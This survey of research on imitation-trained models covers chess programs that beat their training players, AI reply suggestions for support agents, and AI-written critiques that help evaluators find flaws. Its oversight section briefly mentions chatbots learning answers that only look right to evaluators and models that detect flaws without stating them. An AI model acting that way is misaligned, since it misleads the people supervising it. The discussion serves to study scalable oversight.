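In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks to predict the next character in written records of chess games from the free site Lichess. The networks were called ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, after the highest player rating allowed in each one's training games. Each had 50 million parameters and saw only the moves and the result, not the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

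To rate the networks, the team had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A network that failed to write a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a sampling temperature of 1, where a network picks each move about as often as its training predicts, none of the three outplayed the best players in its data. At 0.001, where a network nearly always picks the most probable move, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, while ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its data. If that rating is accurate, ChessFormer 1000 would score over 90% against the strongest players it copied. However, the rating is indirect, because the team had set Stockfish's own rating through games against other bots, and no person played in any of these tests.

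### Why an average cannot win and a vote can

Zhang and colleagues say a model achieves transcendence when it earns a higher average reward than the best of its sources. Suppose *k* players produced the recordings, and each is equally likely to be the source of the move in any position. Write fᵢ(*y* | *x*) for the probability that player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x*. With unlimited data, the cloning loss is lowest when the copy's probabilities are the average of the players':

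f̂(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

The copy's expected reward R is then the average of the players' rewards, which cannot be higher than the best of them:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

This is Proposition 1 in the paper. Proposition 2 covers lower temperatures. If always choosing the copy's most probable move would beat the best player, then sampling at any temperature below some threshold will too. Otherwise, no such threshold exists.

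Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time, and each makes a different mistake the other 60% of the time. A program that copies the three perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the best move gets 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57%. If all three players make the same mistake instead, the program gives that mistake 0.6, and lowering the temperature makes it play worse.

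| Temperature | Best move chosen, different mistakes | Best move chosen, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.3 (as in the Minecraft assistants) | 77% | 21% |
| Near 0 (top choice only) | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, though 40% is not a majority. In an ordinary vote, each player would name their most likely move, and in this example they would name three different mistakes. The copy finds the best move because it adds up the players' probabilities for every move, including the ones they make less often.

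Proposition 3 shows that a model can outplay the one person it copies if that person's mistakes are random. Suppose a player with 30 legal moves deliberately finds the best one 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random. The best move then has a probability of 0.13 and every other move 0.03, so a model that always plays the most likely move is always right. But copying one person doesn't correct a habitual mistake. In Proposition 4, each player is perfect in one kind of position and chooses randomly in the rest. The random choices are spread over many moves, which leaves the specialist's move as the most likely one, so a low-temperature model trained on all the players can play every kind of position well.

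### What changed in the games

The team also examined 100 games between ChessFormer 1000 and the weakest of the Stockfish settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the network chose Stockfish's preferred move only 29.6% of the time, but at a temperature of 1 it would have chosen it 22.6% of the time. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature added an average of 2.15 percentage points to the chance of winning at each move, with relatively large gains in a few positions. These uneven gains fit the theory, since weak players often play sensibly until they make a serious mistake, and different players make different mistakes.

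Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 failed to improve because its data was less varied. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' moves varied most in the 1000 group, less in the 1300 group and least in the 1500 group. But these were mostly opening and endgame positions, and less variety may just mean that better players agree on good moves. The experiment also does not rule out that a rating of about 1500 is the best a network of this size can achieve from a list of moves, whoever it copies.

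### Other ways to outdo the sources

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues call the removal of scattered mistakes "skill denoising" and describe two other routes, "skill selection" and "skill generalisation". They tested all three with facts about fictional people and places, which a language model could not already know. The training text came from simulated experts, each with incomplete knowledge.

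In the denoising experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near the experts' own. Real people share many misconceptions, so their errors would cancel out less completely.

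Skill selection works even when non-experts share a misconception, as long as people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's, so each averages 50% across both. If each wrote 90% of the texts in their own field and the other wrote the rest, a model that copies these texts perfectly is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. Proposition 1 doesn't apply because the two aren't equally likely to be the source in every situation. At work, this could let an assistant combine different colleagues' strengths.

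For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that the copy, at a temperature of 1, can beat both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here r_a(*x*) is the reward expert *a* earns on question *x*, and *g*(*a* | *x*) is the probability that *a* is the source of a recorded answer to *x*. On average, experts who do better on a question must be more likely to be the source of its recorded answers. In the experiments, models trained on answers from experts who each knew only 10% or even 1% of the facts were nearly perfect when there were enough experts. The models were more accurate when the experts kept more closely to their own subjects.

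Skill generalisation means answering questions that none of the sources could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where the founder was born, and the model has to say where the company's founder was born. After training on 80,000 examples of combining two facts known to the same expert, a model correctly answered 34% of questions that combined facts from different experts. A shortcut based on simple patterns in the data got 20%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, its accuracy passed 60%, but that splits the problem into two questions that some expert could answer. The evidence for generalisation is therefore weaker than for the other two routes, and the taxonomy doesn't cover discovering something that isn't in the sources.

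### Knowledge that a copy does not show

*Transcendence* asks how to get the best play out of a copy. Other researchers want a copy that plays at the same level as a particular group of people, including their mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of programs trained to predict the moves of people at a chosen rating. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe the latest version, Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of moves correctly. Maia-2 predicts 52.0% of the same moves and the original 51.6%. (Their Chessformer is unrelated to the ChessFormer networks above.)

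A chess model that imitates a beginner may have learned much more than its moves suggest. Maia-2 takes a rating as an input, so one network can imitate players at many levels. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined positions where the network blundered at the lowest setting but found the best move at higher ones. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy at every setting. Retraining only the final layer, with a separate version for each concept, raised the network's accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%.

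This retraining used the best moves as the correct answers, which ordinary imitation of beginners would not provide. Maia-2 had also learned from both strong and weak players. The result therefore doesn't show that a network trained only on beginners would contain the same knowledge.

### Stronger players as partners

A model that plays better than the people it copied may still be a poor partner for them. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this by pairing a strong program with a weak one. The weak partner was Maia 1100, which copies players at roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess.

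The teams played two kinds of chess. In tag-team chess, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it, and the partners can't consult each other. In hand-and-brain chess, the strong program is the "brain" and names a type of piece, such as a knight. Maia is the "hand" and chooses a move with a piece of that type.

Every opposing team consisted of Leela and another Maia 1100. Leela is an open-source program that learned chess by playing itself, and the version in the tests was well above human level. Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to it:

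- Tree is Maia with a search added, so it plans around the moves that Maia is likely to make.
- Expector uses models of the other players to simulate the next two turns and picks the move or piece with the best average chance of winning.
- Attuned is Leela after further training on 10,000 games played by Leela–Maia teams.

The first two score columns show how each team did against the Leela–Maia team. The last column shows the strong program's score against Leela in ordinary chess.

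| Strong program | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 4.5–12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

(The paper gives slightly different hand-and-brain scores in two places, and Attuned had a separate version for each game.)

Leela was the strongest player by far, but all three alternatives were better partners for Maia in both games. Teams with a second Maia in the strong program's role lost badly, so weakness alone was no advantage. In tag-team games, Expector's moves lowered its team's chance of winning by 0.21 percentage points more per move than Leela's did, but its partner's moves lowered it by 0.84 points less than those of Leela's partner.

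The hand-and-brain tests also included Maia playing without a brain, as a baseline. Maia alone scored 40% against the Leela–Maia team, but only 27.5% with a second Maia as its brain. Help from a copy of equally skilled players therefore made a simulated player of that level worse. Moves lost an average of 4.25 points when the second Maia named the piece, compared with 3.60 for the moves the hand would have chosen by itself. The second Maia was no better at choosing a piece, and its choice could rule out the move its partner preferred.

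Part of the advantage in tag-team chess came from setting traps for the weak player on the other side. A version of Expector that planned only to help its partner scored 57%, while one that planned only to trick the opposing Maia scored 62.5%. A person who wants help with a task usually has no opponent, so the 57% is more relevant to assistance.

The partner also has to resemble the model used for planning. Hamade and colleagues paired Expector with clones of 23 individual players, while it planned with the general Maia model closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela with 18 of the 23 clones. When a weakened Stockfish about as strong as Maia 1100 replaced Maia, Expector scored only 44%. No people played in any of these experiments, and the researchers left that to future work.

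Strong players can also be poor judges of what a weaker team should do. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired a stronger version of Maia with a version of Leela at about the same level. When the two disagreed, a manager chose between their moves. Maia alone scored 40% against the opponent and Leela 35%. With Stockfish as the manager, the team scored at most 50%, although the same Stockfish would have scored 94% playing its own moves. A manager trained only on the results of the team's games scored 54%, even though it was not given the two suggested moves. Stockfish may have done worse because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. In the most unequal teams, neither manager improved on Leela alone.

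Shoresh and Loewenstein took the idea from tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, in which teams of people and computers beat both the best people and the best programs. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) notes that the source of these teams' advantage changed as engines became much stronger.

### Tests with real players

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), Nargund, Caetano and colleagues had 21 club players play hand-and-brain chess with a Maia partner rated 1500. The players' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. Before each move, they chose whether to be the hand or the brain. Against bots with ratings close to their own, they won 13 games, drew four and lost four, a score of 71%.

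An evenly matched player would expect to score about 50% alone, so Maia may have helped. But nobody played without it, everyone played white, which is a slight advantage, and a bot's rating may not match a person's. The study also didn't compare Maia with a stronger partner. Players rated their trust in Maia at 3.0 out of 6 and their cohesion as a team at 2.4. One player began limiting Maia's choices after an early move lost a knight, and another became convinced that Maia was playing badly on purpose.

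The best evidence from real players comes from *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026), which used a clone to choose advice instead of to play. The clone is a network trained on 256 million positions to predict what players of a given rating would do and how their games would end. The paper's method, Valuemax, picks the move with the best predicted result if the player continues at their usual level, whereas Stockfish picks the best move assuming perfect play afterwards, which can leave a weaker player in a position they don't know how to handle.

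Twenty people played 600 games from set positions, each playing ten that began after a human move, ten after Stockfish's move and ten after Valuemax's. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after Valuemax's move than after either of the others (*p* < 0.001). Among the weakest players, the differences exceeded 35 percentage points. Players rated above 2000 did equally well after Valuemax's and Stockfish's moves.

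The team selected positions where it expected Valuemax to do at least 20 points better, so the average benefit in ordinary games would be much smaller. In simulations from random positions, one Valuemax move raised the win rate by about 0.3 to 2.5 points more than one Stockfish move, with the largest gains for the weakest players. Players in the experiment also had the move made for them, whereas people given advice can misunderstand or ignore it.

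Which adviser helps more also depends on how often it steps in. In simulated full games, Valuemax helped 800-rated players more than Stockfish did, even when the adviser chose up to half of their moves. For 2400-rated players, Valuemax's advantage disappeared once the adviser chose more than about 5% of their moves. When the adviser stepped in often enough, Stockfish gave better results at every rating, because it was playing more of the game itself.

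## Customer support: suggestions learned from other agents' conversations

If recordings include people who are better at a job than the user, an assistant that copies them can pass on some of their skill. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a tool meant to do this at a large American company that sells business software. The company's human support agents, most of whom work in the Philippines, answer questions from small-business owners by text chat. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, and agents spend much of that time working out what is wrong.

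The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents. Of these agents, 1,636 used an assistant that suggested what to write next.

### How the tool learned

A separate AI firm built the assistant on a version of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, and fine-tuned it on recorded support chats. The chats are worker demonstrations because they show people doing the same job as the tool's users. The assistant follows the conversation and shows the agent possible replies and links to the company's technical documents. The agent can send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. On average, agents followed 38% of suggestions. When the assistant has too little training data for a situation, it suggests nothing.

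The training went beyond plain imitation. Each recorded chat had labels for whether the agent solved the problem, how long the chat took, and whether the company considered the agent a "top" performer. The AI firm used the labels to find the patterns that best predicted a quick solution, and it deliberately trained the model on top performers' text. The paper doesn't give the loss function or say how much more a top performer's reply counted. One simple way to favour some replies would be to give each one a weight *w*:

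L(π) = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary behavioural cloning. If top performers' replies have larger weights, the model still imitates people, but mostly the best ones.

The firm then added a training stage similar to RLHF to favour replies that express empathy, point to the right documents and avoid unprofessional language. The finished tool was therefore not strictly a cloned assistant. Every user had the complete tool, so the study can't separate the effect of copying from the effect of the later training.

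### A staggered introduction

The company ran a randomised pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. Most of the other users got the tool over the following autumn and winter. They started at different times because only two people ran the training sessions and the company had a limited number of licences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate the tool's effect:

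y_it = α_i + δ_t + β · AI_it + γ X_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of problems agent *i* resolved per hour in month *t*. The term α_i accounts for the agent's usual level, δ_t for anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and X_it for time in the job. AI_it is 1 when the agent has the tool and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β is the gain from the tool, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. Suppose an agent goes from 2.0 to 2.5 resolved problems per hour after getting the tool, while comparable agents without it go from 2.0 to 2.2. The estimated gain is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 problems per hour.

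This is weaker evidence than a large randomised trial, because managers decided who got the tool and when. Before getting the tool, agents resolved 2.0 problems per hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. The equation adjusts for lasting differences like this one, but not for managers picking people who were about to improve.

The main estimate of the gain is 0.30 problems per hour. When the researchers based the comparison on when each agent's whole team began using the tool, the estimate rose to 0.55. For the 22 pilot users it was 0.20, but the researchers could not identify the pilot's control group, so they compared these users with everyone who did not yet have the tool. Other statistical methods gave estimates between 0.22 and 0.58, so the size of the gain is uncertain, though every estimate is positive.

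### Who gained

Agents resolved 1.97 problems per hour before they had the tool, so a gain of 0.30 is 15%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 14% in the 2023 working paper because they divided by a different average. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of chats that ended in a solution, about 82%, did not change significantly, and neither did customer satisfaction in surveys.

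| Skill before the tool | Extra problems resolved per hour | Time in the job | Extra problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
| Second fifth | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

The skill ranking combines speed, solutions and customer satisfaction. Agents in the lowest fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant. Agents in the highest fifth gained essentially nothing on that measure, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found small but statistically significant declines in the quality of these agents' work.

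Ranking workers by past performance can mislead, because people who have had a bad few months tend to improve anyway. The team found no strong sign of this, since productivity rose in the low, middle and high skill groups. Grouping workers by time in the job, which doesn't depend on recent luck, gives the same pattern.

Customers also became more polite. A program scored the tone of their messages from −1 to 1, and the average rose by 0.18 from about 0.14. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. Among agents with less than six months in the job, the rate of leaving fell by about 10 percentage points, from 25%. This estimate is less reliable, because managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

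AI's effect on agents' mood may depend on which channels they work through. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas studied a meal-delivery company where AI improved the mood of agents who worked only by chat, especially newer and weaker ones, but worsened the mood of those who also worked through other channels.

### Why a mixture helps novices more

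Suppose that a novice picks the right next step in a chat 30% of the time, an average agent 60% and one of the best agents 90%. A model that copies all three equally suggests the right step 60% of the time. A second model takes 80% of its training text from the best agents and 10% from each of the other two groups, so it is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 81% of the time. If agents follow four suggestions in ten, without regard to whether they are right, the result is:

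new success rate = 0.6 × own rate + 0.4 × model's rate

| Agent | Alone | With a copy of everyone | With a copy of mostly the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 42% | 50% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 68% |
| Best | 90% | 78% | 86% |

The last column resembles the study's results, with a large gain for novices and a small loss of quality for the best agents. Good agents could avoid the loss by rejecting bad suggestions. A low sampling temperature could also make the model perform better than the mixture where agents make different mistakes, as it did in chess.

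The best agents in the study followed suggestions about as often as other agents did, and both groups followed more of them as the months passed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the best agents may have accepted adequate replies instead of writing better ones. This could eventually make the tool worse, because later versions learn from those agents' chats, but the researchers saw no such decline during the study.

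### Evidence that good practice spread

New agents who had the tool from the start were resolving 2.5 problems per hour after two months. Agents who never had it took eight to ten months to reach about the same level.

Weaker agents also began to write more like the best ones. The team used a language model to represent the meaning of chats as lists of numbers, then measured how similar they were on a scale from 0 to 1. Chats from the lowest and highest fifths of agents scored 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. This rise is substantial, because the best agents' own chats from before and after they got the tool scored only 0.67. Weaker agents changed their writing more than the best agents did. However, two groups that take suggestions from the same program will sound more alike no matter where the program learned those suggestions.

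Outages provide a more direct test of learning. The tool sometimes failed for minutes or hours, leaving agents to work without suggestions. When an outage came a month after an agent got the tool, the agent's chats during it were hardly faster than before the agent had the tool, but after three months they were clearly faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month, but not among those who had followed few.

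The outage estimates are noisy. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages but only 10% to 15% shorter when the tool worked. Losing the tool is unlikely to have made agents faster, so the chats during outages were probably different from the others.

Help from an AI does not always lead to lasting learning, either. In a randomised trial with 573 people, described in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some consultants ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their expertise. Those with ChatGPT did better on the tasks than those without it, but afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions unaided. The support agents had months of practice at one job, which may explain the difference.

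### Other explanations

Faster typing can't account for all of this, because the content of the agents' messages changed. The tool also helped most with the problems an agent had seen least often, shortening those chats by about 15%, compared with 10% for the problems the agent saw most. Agents have to type in both cases, but they are more likely to need advice on an unfamiliar problem.

The language model's general ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. GPT had learned fluent English before it saw any support chats, and agents' English improved with the tool, most of all in the Philippines. General chatbots that have not learned from a user's colleagues also help weaker workers more than stronger ones. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports this for people with less education and summarises two earlier trials. In one, 444 professionals wrote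 faster and better with ChatGPT, and the weaker writers gained more. In the other, with 758 consultants, the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%.

A large gain for novices is therefore not enough to show that the tool passed on colleagues' methods. That explanation is more plausible because the company introduced the tool about two years before ChatGPT, when general models were much weaker, and because many answers depended on the company's own products. But agents could have found some of those answers through the tool's links to technical documents rather than from colleagues' chats. The study did not compare agents who had the tuned model with agents who had the same model without the tuning on top performers, which would be needed to settle the question.

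### Later field studies

The closest follow-up, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports a four-week trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024. Of the 5,940 agents in the trial, all with less than a year in the job, 2,895 were randomly chosen to receive an assistant. The assistant used Alibaba's Qwen language models and had learned from service chats, order details and customer information. The description of its training doesn't mention giving extra weight to better agents' chats. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it.

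Access to the tool cut the time needed to identify a problem by 8% and the length of the whole chat by 1%. Customers' average rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but they were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Agents who used the tool spent no less time typing, so faster typing doesn't explain the gains here either.

The results differed by skill. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest ratings before the trial and fell by 0.28 for the fifth with the highest. Customers of the top fifth also came back with the same problem 0.9 percentage points more often.

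These differences may be exaggerated. Ni and colleagues sorted agents by four weeks of ratings, so some agents were at the top or bottom partly by luck. The gains for the five groups average roughly 0.16 points when weighted equally, four times the overall gain of 0.04. The two figures can agree only if the weakest agents supplied much less of the data. Luck in the sorting is less likely to have exaggerated the rise in repeat contacts, because the team did not sort agents by that measure.

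Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted how the best agents worked, rather than giving them bad advice. The top fifth used suggestions in 18% of chats and the bottom fifth in 39%, and the tool's diagnoses were about equally accurate for both groups. Agents usually handle two or three chats at once. When the best agents used the tool, they spent about 24% longer away from a given chat, mostly after the suggestions had ended, and replied more slowly. The estimate for time away is only weakly significant, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, even perfect suggestions could make skilled people perform worse when they already handle several chats well.

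Other work shows the pattern depends on the task and on how people and the AI divide the work. In *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, a trial with 128 employees of an industrial company, Klier (2026) found that generative AI improved quality and tended to narrow differences between people when they had to organise or create material. When they had to acquire knowledge, average quality fell and the differences widened.

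The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a sales experiment in which a chatbot dealt with customers first and passed the interested ones to 40 human agents. Skilled agents gained more than weaker ones, who took longer over their work because the chatbot had removed the easy cases and offered no guidance on the hard ones.

Alibaba has since tried letting AI handle some chats by itself under an agent's supervision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Jia, 2026) reports that in this randomised trial, chats became shorter but ratings for the chats AI could handle fell substantially. Agents who stepped in preserved quality when the AI had reached a technical limit, but were less successful when the customer was already upset, partly because they put less effort into those chats.

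## Critique writing: cloned critiques that help people find errors

Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback depend on people to tell good answers from bad ones. If those people keep missing a kind of error, such as a subtle bug in a long program, training rewards answers that contain it, and the chatbot may learn to write answers that only look right. This risk grows as AI does more work that nobody can fully check. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight.

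One proposal is to give the evaluator an assistant that points out possible flaws. Checking whether a suggested flaw is real usually takes less effort than reading everything to find one, so with this help the evaluator may judge better than they would alone.

In the first large test, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made a cloned assistant by fine-tuning language models on critiques that people had written. They measured whether evaluators found more flaws with the models' critiques than without them.

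### Training the critic

People judged short summaries, each covering one aspect of a story, a Wikipedia article or a web article. In one example, a story describes an unusually quiet king who turns out to be Steve, a character from Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game.

OpenAI's paid labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about more than 2,000 passages. The team trained a model on these, asked the labelers to critique the model's summaries, trained again, and then asked the labelers to judge the model's critiques. The final model learned all of these tasks together:

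| Task | What the model learned to write | Human examples |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A summary on the given topic | 6,235 |
| Critiqueability | Whether a summary has any flaw (yes or no) | 31,279 |
| Critique | A description of one flaw | 15,277 |
| Helpfulness | Whether a critique is valid and useful (yes or no) | 41,724 |
| Refinement | An improved summary | 14,323 |

The team added 19,194 critiques from other question-answering and summarisation tasks. The loss covered only the parts people had written, and training used no reward. The critiques are worker demonstrations because the labelers who wrote them came from the same pool as the people the model later helped.

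### Flaws found with and without critiques

In the experiment, labelers read a question and a summary and listed every flaw they could find. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model, with the ones it rated most helpful at the top. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it there. The summaries came from three sources: the model, people doing their best, and people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw. That made six conditions, and a different labeler worked on each question in each condition.

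Labelers with critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries from all three sources. Saunders and colleagues show the exact number of flaws found per summary in each condition only in a bar chart, but they give other figures for two of the sources. The margins are one standard error.

| Measure | Summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler found at least one flaw | Model-written | 54% | 78% |
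| Average rating out of 7 | Model-written | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Labeler found the planted flaw | Misleading | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Valid flaws found per summary | Misleading | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | Misleading | 73% | 71% |

The misleading summaries are the most informative because the people who had planted the flaws checked the labelers' lists. With the model's help, labelers listed more real flaws and the share of invalid ones hardly changed, so they probably weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested.

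Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions from the summary, but labelers also found more major and critical flaws. Labelers who saw model critiques took about as long as those who didn't. They used about as many model critiques as unassisted labelers found flaws, and wrote about half as many critiques of their own as unassisted labelers did. This is probably partly because the model had already listed flaws they would have found themselves.

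Helping people find more flaws doesn't necessarily help them judge which summary is better. The team had first asked labelers to compare several summaries, taking the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people made a single labeler significantly more accurate. The model's critiques helped slightly, but the improvement could have been chance, and the team dropped the experiment because a clear result would have needed far more labeling. In a commentary titled *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team calls the work a promising early sign but not yet convincing evidence that the approach would work in practice.

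People also rated the model's critiques as substantially less helpful than human ones, though better than those of a similar model that wasn't trained to write critiques. Labelers therefore benefited from an assistant that was worse at writing critiques than people like themselves.

### Why cloning can work for critiques

Unlike the cloned Minecraft helper, which could not see the blueprint, the critic sees everything its human demonstrators saw, namely the passage, the question and the summary. Its errors are also less likely to build up, because each critique starts afresh from the same text. An evaluator can ignore a bad critique, whereas a wrong block stays in the house until someone removes it.

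The evaluator can look at several critiques at once, whereas a chess program has to settle on one move and so benefits from a low sampling temperature. Eight critiques sampled at a temperature of zero would all be the same, so Saunders and colleagues used eight temperatures from 0 to 1.

Suppose each critique has a 20% chance of exposing a flaw that the evaluator missed. With eight independent critiques, there is about a 17% chance (0.8^8) that all of them fail, and so about an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose also that four in ten critiques are wrong.

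| Critiques shown | Chance of exposing the flaw | Wrong critiques to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 59% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 83% | 3.2 |
| 16 | 97% | 6.4 |

If rejecting a wrong critique takes half a minute, an evaluator who reads eight critiques spends 1.6 minutes on false alarms. Reading sixteen doubles that time and raises the chance of exposing the flaw by only 14 percentage points.

Critiques from the same model are not really independent. If the model can't detect half of the flaws, and each critique has a 0.4 probability of exposing any one of the others, the average probability per flaw is still 0.2. But eight critiques would expose a flaw only 49% of the time, and showing more would hardly help.

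The real critic scored well below 83% on the planted flaws. Labelers missed 73% of these flaws without help and 55% with the critiques, so the critiques helped them catch about a quarter of the flaws they would otherwise have missed. Labelers may also have rejected some correct critiques.

An earlier trial varied how many critiques labelers saw. They found 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. They took about six minutes in each case, even with more to read, perhaps partly because they could copy a critique instead of writing one.

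### Flaws a model detects but does not state

An evaluator would benefit most from a critic that reported every flaw it could detect. To see how close their models came, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities by having a model write two summaries and measuring the quality of the one selected:

- Generating: take either summary at random.
- Judging: take the one that the model considers less likely to have a flaw.
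- Critiquing: have the model critique both, ask a person how serious each criticism is, and take the summary with the less serious one.

The models selected better summaries than chance would, both by judging and by critiquing. Judging worked better, and its advantage did not shrink in larger models. This suggests that the models could detect some poor summaries without being able to explain to a person what was wrong with them. OpenAI's account of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), calls reducing this gap an important priority, particularly for supervising models that might try to mislead people.

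Hidden knowledge about flaws may explain only part of the gap. For example, a model could recognise the style of a labeler whose summaries tend to be poor, without noticing anything wrong with a particular summary. The result also depended on the task. Critiquing did better than judging on addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, perhaps because the test checked each critique against the correct answer, while judging relied on the model's own assessment.

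Cloning may contribute to the gap. Saunders and colleagues note that a model trained only by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written, so it may leave out flaws that labelers usually overlook, even if it can detect them.

### Critics trained with human feedback

Two years later, OpenAI used a reward to train CriticGPT, a model that reviews code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had changed. They then ranked several critiques of each program, which was easier because they already knew of at least one bug in it. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. A search procedure also generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose one based on its predicted rating and length.

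Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. ChatGPT also caught many more than the contractors when simply asked for a critique, so CriticGPT's training accounts for only part of its lead.

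Contractors who edited a critique from CriticGPT missed fewer serious problems than contractors working alone, but included more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Compared with CriticGPT alone, they did not find more problems, but they included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Whether the pair did better than CriticGPT alone therefore depends on how much false claims matter.

CriticGPT also flagged problems in mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated flawless. When a second person reviewed a flagged answer with the critique, they lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave flawless-rated answers similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The rates differ both because the critic selected the flagged answers and because the reviewers read its critiques.

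McAleese and colleagues did not test a critic that only copied human critiques, so their results don't show how much the reward added to imitation. *Critique-RL* (2025) gives worked examples in which a critic missed errors after supervised fine-tuning but found them after reinforcement learning. However, these examples were selected, and the critiques went to another language model, not a person.

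By 2025 OpenAI was using a critic in everyday work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that can run code and read the whole project. They deliberately let it miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

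Suppose checking a comment takes two minutes and a false alarm wastes three more. If catching a real bug would save 30 minutes later, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 15% chance of being right. If the problem is minor and catching it would save only three minutes, the chance has to be above 83%.

Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but some changes may have been unnecessary. Trębacz and colleagues report no comparison with developers who didn't have the reviewer. They also warn that teams could start treating a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

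### When assistance makes people less accurate

An evaluator who can reject a bad critique won't always do so. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, examined this with people who checked facts in 280 AI-written sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. The AI judged 60.5% of them correctly, and people working alone did better. Separate groups worked either alone or with one of nine kinds of help from the AI.

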